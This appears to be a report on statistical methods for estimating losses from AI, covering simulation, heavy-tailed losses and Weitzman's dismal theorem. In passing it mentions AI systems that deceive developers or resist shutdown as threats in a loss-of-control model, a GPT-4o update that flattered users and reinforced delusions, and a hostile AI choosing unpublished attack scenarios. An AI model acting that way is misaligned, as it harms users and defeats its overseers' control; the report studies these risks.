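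Most current models treat their inputs as independent, according to Jackson and colleagues. One reason is that experts would have to estimate a correlation for every pair of inputs, and the number of pairs rises from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. Each added correlation is also uncertain, which can cancel the benefit of including it. These problems are a reason to use few inputs, or to link many inputs through a shared cause such as the AI system's ability.

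### What the simulation produced

Once the distributions and links are set, analysts run the simulation and usually summarise the recorded losses with a mean and some quantiles, such as the values that 5% and 95% of draws fall below. An exceedance curve gives more detail. It shows the share of draws that exceed each size of loss, so a reader can look up the chance of losing more than $1 billion, for example.

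Murray and colleagues ran their models for two levels of AI. One matched the best scores they had in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% of the Cybench problems and an OpenAI system completed 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The other was a hypothetical system that could solve every problem in both collections. The expected loss was higher with the 2025 systems than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise in email fraud by amateurs, and losses were higher still with the hypothetical system.

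The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The AI estimators' explanation was that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the fall is an artefact of their ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the no-AI model. Overconfidence alone can therefore make a risk appear to shrink. In the PERT example above, cutting the maximum from $1 million to $200,000 lowers the mean from $242,000 to $108,000, although the best guess is still $100,000.

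The human experts' results for ransomware against small firms were so lopsided that the mean was higher than three quarters of the draws. A lognormal distribution is this lopsided only if σ is above 1.35, so the top of its 90% range is at least 85 times the bottom. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and put more trust in comparisons between scenarios.

### Uncertain rates and chance events

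Each draw gives an expected yearly loss, i.e. the average over many imaginary years, so the results vary between draws only because the experts are unsure of the inputs. If they knew every input exactly, this spread would vanish, but real losses would still vary from year to year by chance.

The distinction matters most for rare events. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 billion, and an analyst thinks it is equally likely to happen on average once every 100 years or once every 10 years. A simulation that records expected yearly losses will return either $1 billion or $10 billion. The actual loss would be zero in most years and at least $100 billion in a few. A government that set aside $10 billion, the worst result in the simulation, would be $90 billion short the first time the disaster happened.

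To show both kinds of uncertainty, the analyst can sample at two levels:

1. Draw the uncertain quantities, such as the yearly rate of disasters and their average cost.
2. Hold those values fixed and simulate many years. For each year, draw the number of disasters and a cost for each one, and add up the costs.
3. Plot an exceedance curve from those years.
4. Return to the first step and repeat.

The result is a family of curves. Each curve describes chance, and the gaps between the curves come from not knowing the rate. If disasters strike independently of one another at a constant rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of none is exp(−rate). For the $100 billion disaster this gives:

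| | Once in 100 years | Once in 10 years | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $1 billion | $10 billion | $5.5 billion |
| At least one disaster in a year | 1.0% | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| At least one in ten years | 9.5% | 63.2% | 36.4% |
| Two or more in ten years | 0.5% | 26.4% | 13.4% |

If the rate were known to be 0.055 a year, the average of the two possible rates, the chance of two or more disasters in ten years would be only 10.6%. Uncertainty about the rate raises that chance, because one disaster makes it more likely that the higher rate is the true one.

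A standard rule splits the total variance between the two sources:

variance of loss = average variance for a given rate + variance of the expected loss across rates

In this example, uncertainty about the rate accounts for less than 4% of the variance in losses over a single year but 79% over a century. This is because good and bad luck partly cancel out over the years, while an error in the rate skews every year in the same direction. Research can reduce this uncertainty, so it does most to improve long-range forecasts. A government needs reserves or insurance to cover bad luck in a given year.

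Two-level sampling takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 draws of the rate with 1,000 simulated years each require a million runs. An analyst who only wants the overall chance of a large loss can simulate a single year for each draw of the rate. Two-level sampling is necessary only for separating uncertainty about the rate from random variation between years.

### Which inputs drive the spread

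A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs account for most of the uncertainty in the result. Murray and colleagues use a measure known as Borgonovo's delta. It compares the distribution of the loss before and after the analyst learns the true value of one input:

δ = ½ × average of ∫ | f(loss) − f(loss given the input) | d(loss)

Here f is the probability density, and the average is over the input's possible values. Delta is zero if learning the input would leave the distribution unchanged, and it is at most one. Unlike measures that divide up the variance, it doesn't depend mainly on a few extreme draws.

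The $2 billion measure from the previous section shows how to calculate delta. It has a 25% chance of a $1 billion benefit, a 50% chance of $3 billion and a 25% chance of $9 billion. If the analyst learns that the cut in risk is the smaller one, these probabilities become 50%, 50% and zero. The changes add up to 0.5, and half of that is 0.25. The larger cut gives the same answer, so delta is 0.25 for the cut in risk. The same steps give 0.25 for the size of the loss.

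In the cyberattack models, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so no single factor stood out as the one to study first. Murray and colleagues also calculated each factor's contribution to the increase in losses from AI. Because the factors multiply, each one's share is the logarithm of its increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. In the invented example where losses tripled, the rise in success rates accounts for 43% of the increase, the extra groups for 37% and the extra damage for 20%. In the real models, no factor contributed the most in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker never contributed the most.

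A government should pay to learn an input only if the answer could change its decision. Delta measures how much an input moves the distribution, so even an input with a high delta may not be worth paying to learn. For the $2 billion measure, learning both the cut in risk and the size of the loss is worth up to $250 million, but learning only one of them is worth nothing. Without further information, the government would go ahead with the measure, and it should still do so if it learns that the cut is the larger one. If the cut is the smaller one, the average benefit is $2 billion, exactly the measure's cost, so the government gains nothing by changing its decision. The same holds for the size of the loss.

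### Narrow inputs, narrow answers

A simulation can also make a poorly understood risk look well measured. A preprint from June 2026 estimates the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bow-tie diagram, a tool from industrial safety with the feared event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The left side has six threats, such as an AI system that deceives its developers or one that resists shutdown. Each has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might stop it. For deliberate misuse, the starting probability is 10%, and the two barriers fail 45% and 55% of the time, which gives about 2.5% (10% × 45% × 55%). The total risk is the sum of the six threats' probabilities.

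The median of the 1,000 draws was 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. That would be a remarkably narrow interval for any forecast to 2070, and the same preprint quotes expert estimates from 10% to 80% for loss of control over superintelligent systems.

The precision comes from two assumptions. The first is that every input has a narrow range. For example, the modellers assume that controls on computing power fail between 30% and 50% of the time, although nobody has tried them against the systems in question. According to the notes, the modellers inferred many of the ranges, which no source gives directly.

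The second assumption is that all 23 inputs on the left side are independent, so in almost every run some high draws offset some low ones. But controls on computing power are a barrier against three different threats, and they would presumably work or fail against all three together. If all the inputs rose and fell together, the same published ranges would give a 90% interval of about 6% to 23%. The preprint's own sensitivity test, which moved the six starting probabilities together, gave a risk of 8.2% with all six at their lowest values and 17.9% with all six at their highest. Both results are well outside the preprint's 90% interval.

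With 1,000 draws, the sampling error in the mean is already below a tenth of a percentage point, so more draws would not have helped. The interval shows how the chosen inputs combine, and it can be no more reliable than their ranges and the assumption that the inputs are independent.

### A different structure

Wider ranges would not change the form of Carlsmith's model, which does not include when each of its six steps happens. Bates later built a version that does. In it, an AI catastrophe takes time to unfold, and in the meantime researchers may find a way to make AI safe, or an unrelated disaster may happen. The outcome depends on which of the three comes first.

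Bates held the probability of each step at its average and drew the dates from survey answers, thousands of times. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. A simpler model that uses only the survey's median dates misses this drop. The median dates are the mid-2050s for catastrophe and 2060 for a solution to the safety problem, so in that model the solution always arrives too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first, and the catastrophe never happens in simulation runs that use their dates.

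The exercise shows that a plausible change to the model's structure can lower the estimate by almost a third, which sampling from the first model's probabilities could not have revealed. The new figure is not necessarily more accurate, though. Bates optimistically assumed that researchers would solve the safety problem all at once and remove the risk entirely. Some of the removed risk also shifted to other disasters, such as nuclear war, so the total risk to humanity fell by less than three percentage points.

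The usual response is to build several models. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants largely favoured this, and they point to weather forecasting, where meteorologists combine models and give more weight to those with better records. Models of AI catastrophe have no such records, so any weights would be a matter of judgement. But a policymaker can sometimes choose between two safety measures even when the models disagree on the size of the loss, provided the same measure ranks higher in every model.

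### Losses that nobody has imagined

Every model so far starts from a list of ways things can go wrong, and anything missing from the list counts as zero. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a routine for making the list longer. One group writes detailed stories of disasters that have never happened. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurance companies, then estimates how likely each disaster is and how much it would cost. An agency adds the results to what is known from real events, publishes the new total, and commissions the next story.

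The US Treasury already asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary terrorist attack, such as a radiological bomb set off at a stated place and time in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues would extend this to AI and also ask for probabilities.

Their loss model keeps the frequency of disasters apart from their size, like the two-level sampling above. If a type of disaster strikes at a yearly rate λ, and its cost has mean ξ and standard deviation s, then

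mean yearly loss = λξ, and variance of the yearly loss = λ(s² + ξ²)

Suppose the underwriters think a certain disaster happens once in 200 years and costs $50 billion on average, with a standard deviation of $50 billion. The disaster adds $250 million a year to the expected loss, and the standard deviation of its yearly loss is $5 billion, twenty times as much. An analyst who never thought of this disaster would leave out both. Repeating the calculation for many scenarios builds up a distribution of total losses.

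Having one group write the disaster scenarios and another, the underwriters, estimate their probabilities is meant to prevent both alarm and complacency. A vivid story can make a disaster seem likely, and underwriters who did not write it are freer to put its probability close to zero. But Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that if both groups are anxious, the procedure can produce too high an estimate of the risk and lead to a needless ban.

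It is also unclear which events an underwriter's probability should cover. A scenario as specific as an attack on one street corner at eleven o'clock on a given Tuesday has almost no chance of happening exactly as described, so the estimate is useful only if it covers a class of similar events. If classes overlap, the total includes some losses twice.

Carpenter and colleagues offer the procedure as a framework and don't estimate any AI losses with it. They treat disasters as independent, but note that real attacks often cluster after someone discovers a new weakness. They also warn that an AI system with harmful goals could read the published stories and choose something nobody had written about, which is a reason to keep some of them secret. The mathematics also requires a finite average loss, which some power-law tails don't have.

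### No catastrophes to test against

An insurer can check a flood model against decades of floods, but the disasters in these AI models haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest testing the models' individual parts. For example, researchers can run trials in which novices attempt a task with and without an AI system, then compare the difference in performance with what the experts predicted. Modellers can also record every assumption and revisit the model when one fails or when a much more capable system appears.

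Such updates would have to be frequent. Most of the models describe one typical attack on defenders who don't react. Murray and colleagues leave out any improvement in defences, reasoning that attackers will probably adopt AI sooner than defenders, and they assume that attackers can get around the safeguards on AI systems. Both choices raise the estimated losses.

Leaving out scenarios lowers a model's loss estimates, and some workshop participants thought that many current models are best read as lower bounds. If the losses a policy would prevent in the modelled scenarios already exceed its cost, adding scenarios will strengthen the case for it. If they fall short, the policy might still be worthwhile, but the model can't show whether it is.

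The largest losses are the hardest to estimate. Murray and colleagues expect the damage per attack to have a fat tail, meaning that rare, enormous losses make up much of the average. Their experts gave a range around a typical value and had to allow for such losses intuitively, which people do badly. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the tail separately in future and reporting both the expected loss and the chance that losses exceed a given amount.

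## Heavy tails and why simulated averages can mislead

Rare, enormous losses can distort a simulation, and how badly depends on how quickly their probability falls as they get larger. Statisticians describe this with the tail of a distribution, which is the chance P(X > x) that a loss X exceeds a large amount x.

### Thin, heavy and power-law tails

A tail is thin if it falls at least as fast as some exponential curve, so that P(X > x) stays below C × exp(−cx) for some positive numbers C and c. A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than every such curve, however small c is. A power-law tail is a heavy tail in which, for large x,

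P(X > x) ≈ C × x^(−α)

Doubling the loss then divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^α, whether the loss goes from $1 billion to $2 billion or from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. Taleb (2020) calls this property scalability in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. Some authors instead quote the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1.

The normal distribution has a thin tail. The lognormal has a heavy tail that isn't a power law. The Pareto distribution follows a power law all the way from its minimum, m:

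P(X > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

To compare them, suppose that in all three the median loss is $1 billion and the chance of losing more than $10 billion is 1%. (The normal distribution also allows negative losses, which don't matter here.)

| Chance of losing more than | Normal | Lognormal | Pareto (α = 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| $20 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 810 | 1 in 325 |
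| $100 billion | about 10⁻¹⁴⁴ | 1 in 610,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| $1 trillion | effectively zero | 1 in 670 billion | 1 in 250,000 |

Each tenfold increase in the loss divides its chance by 50 under the Pareto distribution, while under the lognormal the first tenfold increase divides it by about 6,000 and the next by about a million. At $20 billion the two chances still differ by a factor of only 2.5, so an analyst with records of moderately large losses would struggle to tell which distribution applies, even though the chances differ by a factor of more than two million at $1 trillion.

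### How much of the mean lies in the tail

A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean. A Pareto distribution has one only if α is above 1:

mean = αm ÷ (α − 1)

At α = 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, so losses between $1 billion and $10 billion add as much to the mean as losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and the same holds for every tenfold band above that. There is no last band, so the mean is infinite. At α = 1.1, each band adds 79% as much as the one before, so the mean is finite but builds up over a huge range of losses. The variance is infinite for any α up to 2 because it depends on the squares of the losses.

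The worst fraction p of cases accounts for this share of the mean:

share = p^(1 − 1/α)

The worst 0.1% of cases account for 1% of the expected loss when α = 3 and 53% when α = 1.1. With α = 1.1, the worst one in a million cases alone account for 28%.

### What happens to a simulated average

A one-in-a-million event has a 99% chance of never appearing in a run of 10,000 draws. If the event would cost $100 trillion, it adds $100 million to the true expected loss. In 99% of runs, it adds nothing to the simulated average. In nearly all the others, it appears once and adds $10 billion, which is a hundred times too much. Averaging over many runs would give the right figure, but no single run comes close to it.

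A heavy tail creates the same problem at every scale. A Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and a minimum loss of $1 million has a mean of $11 million. Losses in the top 0.01% of the distribution account for 43% of that mean, but 37% of runs of 10,000 draws contain none of them. The average in those runs is about $6.2 million. Most of the other runs contain one or two such losses, which are usually too small to close the gap. By a rough calculation, about nine runs in ten understate the mean, and a few overstate it enormously.

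More draws do help as long as the mean exists, but sometimes very slowly. If the variance is finite, the typical error of the average shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of draws, so ten times the accuracy takes 100 times as many draws. For α between 1 and 2, the rate follows from the size of the largest draw. Among n Pareto draws, the largest is typically around m × n^(1/α), since a single draw exceeds that amount with probability 1/n. Its effect on the average is its size divided by n, so the error shrinks only as

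n^(−(1 − 1/α))

At α = 1.1, the error shrinks in proportion to the number of draws raised to the power −1/11, so ten times the accuracy takes 10¹¹ times as many draws. *Quadratic Speed-up in Infinite Variance Quantum Monte Carlo* (2024) gives the corresponding rule for other distributions with infinite variance.

| α | Mean, as a multiple of the minimum | Share of the mean from the worst 1 in 1,000 | Increase in draws for ten times the accuracy |
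|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1% | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 3 | 10% | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 5 | 25% | 100,000 times |
| 1.1 | 11 | 53% | 10¹¹ times |

Taleb also calculates how many draws from a one-tailed distribution give an average as stable as that of 30 draws from a normal distribution. The answer is 737 for α = 1.5, about 1.9 million for α = 1.25, and about 2 × 10¹⁴ for α = 1.125. Many more than 30 draws can be necessary even when the variance is finite. Taleb's *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) gives a figure of 543 for a Pareto distribution with α = 3.

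Analysts usually report a simulated average with a margin of error based on the spread of the draws. This margin relies on the central limit theorem, under which the averages of many runs follow a normal curve. When α is between 1 and 2, the averages follow a lopsided "stable law" instead, as *Point Process-based Monte Carlo estimation* (2014) notes for the Pareto distribution. The usual margin of error is then invalid, but the software will still print one because any finite set of draws has a finite spread.

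If α is 1 or less, the average never settles. It tends to rise as the run gets longer, because longer runs reach further into the tail. With α = 0.8, a run with 10,000 times as many draws typically gives an average about ten times as high.

The same bias arises when analysts take their input distributions from past data. For example, resampling historical floods to plan flood defences gives zero probability to any flood worse than the worst on record. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) tested how well such resampling estimates the probability of rare events. With heavy-tailed inputs, small datasets tended to give probabilities that were too low, and the method needed about a million data points to do as well as it did with 1,000 points from thin-tailed inputs.

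One way around this is to fit a power law to the data and calculate the mean from its exponent. Taleb reports a study of war deaths in which this gave a mean 3.3 to 3.8 times the average of the recorded wars, depending on the minimum size of war the researchers included. The fitted mean accounts for wars worse than any so far, but it depends on the assumption that the power law continues beyond the data.

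### Signs of trouble

The simplest check is to plot the running mean, which is the average of all draws so far. The line soon flattens if the tail is thin, but if the tail is heavy it drifts downwards for long stretches and jumps whenever a draw produces a very large loss.

Another check is to calculate how much of the total comes from the largest draw. If the mean exists, this share should shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. The check also works on powers of the data, and Taleb applied it to the fourth powers of price changes, which determine how reliable an estimate of the variance is. Over 55 years of the S&P 500 stock index, one observation made up about 80% of the sum of fourth powers, compared with under 1% for a normal distribution.

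A more formal check estimates the exponent α by fitting a Pareto-type curve to the largest draws. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, work with k, which is 1/α. The variance is finite if k is below 0.5. Up to about 0.7, they get usable averages by replacing the largest values with those expected under the fitted curve, though this adds a small bias. Above about 0.7, the average converges too slowly to be practical, and if k is 1 or more, the mean doesn't exist.

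*Pareto diagnostics*, a guide from the makers of the statistical software Stan, applies the check to 4,000 simulated draws from several heavy-tailed distributions. One of them has no mean, yet the usual convergence checks looked good, and the software printed a mean of 0.33 with a standard error of 1.5. The estimate of k was 1.0, which correctly indicated that there was no mean. But with only 400 draws, the estimate of k was 0.95, just low enough to suggest that a mean exists.

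No check can detect an event that the simulation hasn't drawn yet. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) gives an example in which all cases have the same value except one in N, and that one accounts for about half of the total. Until the rare case is drawn, the running mean stays flat and the largest draw is no bigger than the rest. The analyst has to know from the structure of the model that such a case is possible.

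### Sampling the rare cases on purpose

The simplest repair is to take the catastrophe out of the main simulation and calculate its contribution separately:

expected loss = P(catastrophe) × mean loss in a catastrophe + P(no catastrophe) × mean loss otherwise

Every draw in the catastrophe branch describes a catastrophe, so a few thousand draws may be enough to estimate the branch's mean loss. Stratified sampling extends this to several branches. An analyst might divide losses into ordinary, severe and extreme layers of known probability, draw 1,000 cases from each, and weight each layer's average by its probability.

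Importance sampling makes the rare cases common in a single simulation and corrects for it afterwards. The computer draws from a substitute distribution, known as the proposal, and multiplies each result by a weight:

weight = probability under the real distribution ÷ probability under the proposal

Suppose a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and would cost either $50 trillion or $150 trillion, with both equally likely. The true expected loss is $100 million. The steps are:

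1. Draw a catastrophe half of the time instead of one time in a million.
2. Give each catastrophe a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.5, or two in a million. The two possible losses then count as $100 million and $300 million.
3. Count every other draw as zero, since nothing is lost.
4. Average all the draws. Half are zero, a quarter are $100 million and a quarter are $300 million, so the average comes out close to $100 million.

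With 10,000 draws, the standard error is about $1.2 million, or 1.2% of the answer. Plain simulation would need about 8 billion draws to reach the same standard error.

For a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and minimum m, the best proposal is another Pareto distribution with the same minimum and an exponent of 0.1. A draw of x then has weight 11m ÷ x, so every draw contributes exactly 11m, the true mean, and one draw is enough to estimate it.

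A proposal distribution whose tail is too thin can make the estimate worse, because the largest losses rarely come up and carry very large weights when they do. Vehtari and colleagues show this with two ordinary exponential distributions for which the importance weights have infinite variance. Their estimates still jumped sharply after 100,000 draws.

These methods speed up the calculation, but the analyst still has to supply the shape of the tail. If the analyst assumes an α of 1.1 and the true value is 1.05, the calculated mean will be 11 times the minimum when it should be 21 times, and the analyst can't detect the error by changing the proposal. The methods also fail when α is 1 or less, because the mean is then infinite. The best proposal for a Pareto distribution would need an exponent of α − 1, which is zero or negative in this case, and no probability distribution can have such an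 exponent. Calculating the catastrophe branch separately doesn't help, because the mean loss in that branch is also infinite. The analyst then has to calculate something else, such as the mean with losses capped or the probability that the loss exceeds a given amount.

### A model that needed billions of draws

The research group Rethink Priorities released its *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* in 2023 to compare charitable projects, including ones that reduce the risk of human extinction. The model used 150,000 draws by default. When users extended the model far into the future, the average benefit of a project to reduce extinction risk was positive in some runs and negative in others. The average settled only after billions of draws.

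In most draws, the project changes nothing, either because there was no disaster to prevent or because the disaster happens anyway. Suppose a project matters in one draw out of 100,000. A run of 150,000 draws would contain 1.5 such cases on average, and 22% of runs would contain none. The value varies enormously between cases because it depends on how long humanity survives and how fast it spreads through space. Doubling the speed of expansion multiplies the volume of space people reach by eight. Projects in the model can also backfire and cause extinction, so one extreme draw can determine whether the average is positive or negative.

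Because the averages did eventually settle, the trouble was probably a huge variance and not a missing mean. Factoring the model, as when one calculates a catastrophe branch separately, would have avoided much of it. In the online discussion of *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, a reader asked why the team hadn't calculated the results exactly. A developer replied that simulation let them build any kind of model, whereas exact methods stop working once a model becomes too complicated. A former contractor later wrote code for exact and numerical methods but hadn't got the full model to run on it, because much of the model's code treats every distribution as a list of draws.

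Rethink Priorities found that the long-run value of the extinction projects came mostly from extreme values of a few very uncertain inputs, so a somewhat arbitrary choice of range for those inputs could determine the result. The model also treats its inputs as independent. If projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would expand fastest, their expected value might be hugely negative.

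### Are losses from AI heavy-tailed?

Nobody has enough data on AI disasters to measure their tail, so the case for a heavy tail rests on mechanisms and on comparisons with other risks. One mechanism is multiplication, as in the four-factor cyberattack models. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution. A product of many independent factors therefore tends towards a lognormal distribution, which has a heavy tail but a finite mean.

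A power law can arise if harm keeps multiplying until someone stops it. Suppose the damage from a self-spreading program or an engineered virus keeps doubling, and defenders have a fixed chance s of stopping it before each doubling. The size of the damage then has a power-law tail with

α = −log₂(1 − s)

If s is 50%, half of the outbreaks that reach any given size go on to double, so α is 1 and the mean is infinite. If s is 60%, α is 1.3 and the mean is finite. If s is 40%, α is 0.74 and the mean is again infinite. A modest difference in the defenders' success therefore determines whether the expected loss is finite. Real defenders probably try harder as an outbreak grows, which would thin the tail, and the number of potential victims limits an outbreak's size.

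Copied systems add a different danger because they can all fail together. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $10 million. If the failures are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a year is below one in a million. If all the firms use one model that fails everywhere at once, there is a 1% chance each year of 1,000 failures, which would cost $10 billion in total. The expected loss is $100 million a year in both cases. Sharing a model makes extreme losses far more likely, but it doesn't create a power law by itself, since the total can't exceed the combined losses of all the firms.

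Such concentration already exists. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents. In 2025 one of them, OpenAI, released an update that made GPT-4o more agreeable. It withdrew the update a week later, after many users found that the model flattered people and could reinforce their delusions. Most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from another supplier, which limits the damage from a fault at any one company but wouldn't help against a weakness that all the models share.

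Trout and colleagues see signs in the record of AI incidents that the tail of losses is thickening. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, saying that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. They conclude that losses could become heavy-tailed if developers and insurers do little to control extreme risks. But the record is weak evidence of a thickening tail, because incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 by their own index, and the largest loss usually grows with the number of incidents even if the distribution hasn't changed.

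*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives a more theoretical argument, using a model in which a control parameter c, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks on a system, varies at random. The system stays safe, with zero loss, while c is below a critical value, and jumps to a new, harmful state when c exceeds it. Perrier argues that the chance of an extreme loss is essentially the chance that c crosses this threshold, and that the losses have a Pareto-like tail.

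The second claim requires one of two further assumptions. The first is that the loss is unlimited right at the threshold, for example

loss = A ÷ (c − threshold)^q

An extreme loss then occurs when c lands just above the threshold, and the tail is a power law with α = 1/q even if c itself varies very little. But this also means that a system barely over the line does more damage than one far beyond it, which would need some explanation. The alternative is that the loss grows with the distance past the threshold:

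loss = A × (c − threshold)^q

In that case the loss has a power-law tail only if c has one. If q is 1 and c follows a normal distribution, the loss has a thin tail. Perrier's theorem assumes that c has a power-law tail, but the worked example behaves like the normal case. The model identifies conditions under which a threshold would produce a power law, but it contains no data, so it does not show that real AI systems meet them.

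Analysts can also put a heavy tail into a model directly. For a warehouse where AI-driven robots replace older machines, Perrier's *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests starting from the known distribution for the older machines and adding a small probability ε of a draw from a heavy-tailed one. Experts would choose ε and how heavy the tail is until there is enough data to correct their estimates. The choice of tail matters because if its α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite for any ε above zero, however small.

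The closest real data come from cyber insurance. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for incidents that hit more than one organisation. They found over 150, connected to more than 5,000 claims. A power law with a density exponent of 1.74 fitted the number of victims per incident well. This means α is 0.74, and an incident ten times as large is only about 5.5 times as rare. If losses followed the same law without limit, each tenfold band of losses would add about 1.8 times as much to the expected loss as the band below it, and the mean would be infinite.

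Several reasons weigh against applying that exponent to AI catastrophes. A lognormal distribution and a power law with a cut-off, which both have finite means, fitted slightly better, although the differences were too small to be conclusive. The data also count victims, not dollars. If the dollar loss grew only as the number of victims to the power 0.7, its α would be 0.74 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.06, and its mean would be finite. Henderson and colleagues cite research showing that the loss per record falls in larger data breaches. They also point out that companies that heard about the NotPetya attack while it was happening switched off their computers to avoid infection.

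Their extrapolation illustrates how uncertain such tails are. They expect an incident 100 times as large as the biggest in their data, with losses of perhaps $200 billion, about once every 206 years. When they repeated the analysis on resampled versions of the data, the standard deviation of the 206-year estimate was 621 years.

Deaths can't exceed the population, so the expected number of deaths is finite whatever the exponent. But the limit is so high that simulations rarely reach it. If disasters kill at least 1,000 people and follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1, only one in 8 million would reach 8 billion deaths. Until a run has millions of draws, its average tends to drift upwards much as it would without a limit.

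## Why unknown parameters make extreme losses weigh more

The heavy tails in the previous section came from the way harm spreads or from curves fitted to past losses. A heavy tail can also arise because the analyst doesn't know a distribution's parameters. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) showed that a thin-tailed distribution acquires a power-law tail once the analyst treats its spread as unknown. The value of protecting the future can then be infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

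Weitzman's example was climate change, starting from 22 published studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Averaged across the studies, the chance of more than 7°C was about 5%. To allow roughly for the extra carbon that warming would release, for instance from thawing permafrost, Weitzman assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Weitzman called these figures "unbelievably crude". The theorem is about the consequences of having such poor estimates, and doesn't depend on these particular ones.

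Weitzman calls the problem structural uncertainty, but in the terms of the earlier sections it is parameter uncertainty, because the unknown is a parameter of the distribution and not the form of the model.

### From an unknown spread to an infinite value

The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Present consumption is 1, and future consumption, C, is what people have left after all climate damage. An extra unit of consumption matters more to people who have little. Weitzman models this with constant relative risk aversion, η, which makes the value of an extra unit (its marginal utility) equal to C^(−η). With η = 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people left with 1% of it.

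The theorem is about V, the amount of present consumption that people should give up for one extra unit that is certain to arrive in the future:

V = β × mean of C^(−η)

Here β is the discount factor. Suppose that y, the natural logarithm of C, follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Then

V = β × exp(−ημ + η²s² ÷ 2)

This is finite for every s, but it rises extremely fast as s grows.

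A mixture of two normal distributions shows what happens when s is uncertain. Let η = 2, μ = 0 and β = 1, and suppose an analyst is 99% sure that s is 0.5 but sees a 1% chance that it is 2. The two values of s give a V of 1.65 and 2,981, so

V = 0.99 × 1.65 + 0.01 × 2,981 ≈ 31

A single normal distribution with the same overall variance gives a V of only 1.8. The difference comes from the tail. The chance that consumption falls below 5% of today's level is about 1 in 1,500 under the mixture and 1 in 90 million under the single normal distribution. If the analyst also allowed a one-in-a-million chance that s is 4, V would rise from 31 to about 79 million.

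In the full model, s can be any positive number, and the analyst learns about it from data:

1. Before seeing any data, the analyst gives each possible s a weight proportional to s^(−k). These weights are the prior, and a larger k puts less weight on large values of s.
2. The analyst observes n independent values of y. Weitzman suggests thinking of each one as the finding of a scientific or economic study.
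3. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data. Very small values of s drop out because they can't explain the scatter in the data. Large values remain possible, with a weight that falls as s^(−(n + k)).
4. The analyst averages the normal distributions over all values of s, using these weights. The average is a Student t-distribution, whose density falls as |y|^(−(n + k)) far from the centre.
5. V is β times the mean of exp(−ηy) under this distribution. As y falls, exp(−ηy) grows exponentially while the density shrinks only as a power of |y|, so the mean is infinite.

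The exponent of the density is n + k, so the tail exponent α is n + k − 1. Even a large α offers no protection here, because the power law applies to the logarithm of consumption, which makes the tail much heavier than a power law in the loss itself.

More data delay the explosion but don't prevent it. If n + k is 11, the probability falls by a factor of about 1,000 each time a large s doubles. Going from s = 1 to s = 2 multiplies the value of an extra unit by only about 400, which doesn't make up for the lower probability. Going from 2 to 4 multiplies it by about 26 billion, which more than makes up for it. For any finite n, the value eventually grows faster than the probability falls.

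This is hard to detect from observations near the middle of the distribution. With 50 observations and k = 1, the chance of a result more than three standard deviations below the mean is 0.21%, compared with 0.13% under a normal distribution. At ten standard deviations, the chance is about ten billion times the normal figure.

The theorem holds for almost any starting distribution, not just a normal one, and for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman sets a small minimum level of consumption, linked to the value of a statistical life, and proves that V grows without limit as that minimum approaches zero.

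Weitzman concluded that disasters deserve more weight in an analysis when their probabilities are vague, and that the tail may matter more than the discount rate, which climate economists were then debating. Anyone who leaves the tail out should have to justify doing so. Monte Carlo simulations can miss the tail's effect, however many draws they use, if the modeller has cut off the range of outcomes in advance.

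### The choice of prior

Weitzman defends the prior s^(−k) by arguing that a decision shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement. Only priors of this form treat all scales alike. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) takes the argument seriously but doubts that it applies to consumption growth. Someone who knows nothing about a length should reason the same way in metres and in feet, but it is much less clear why beliefs about consumption growth should have this symmetry, or whether a single scale parameter governs that growth.

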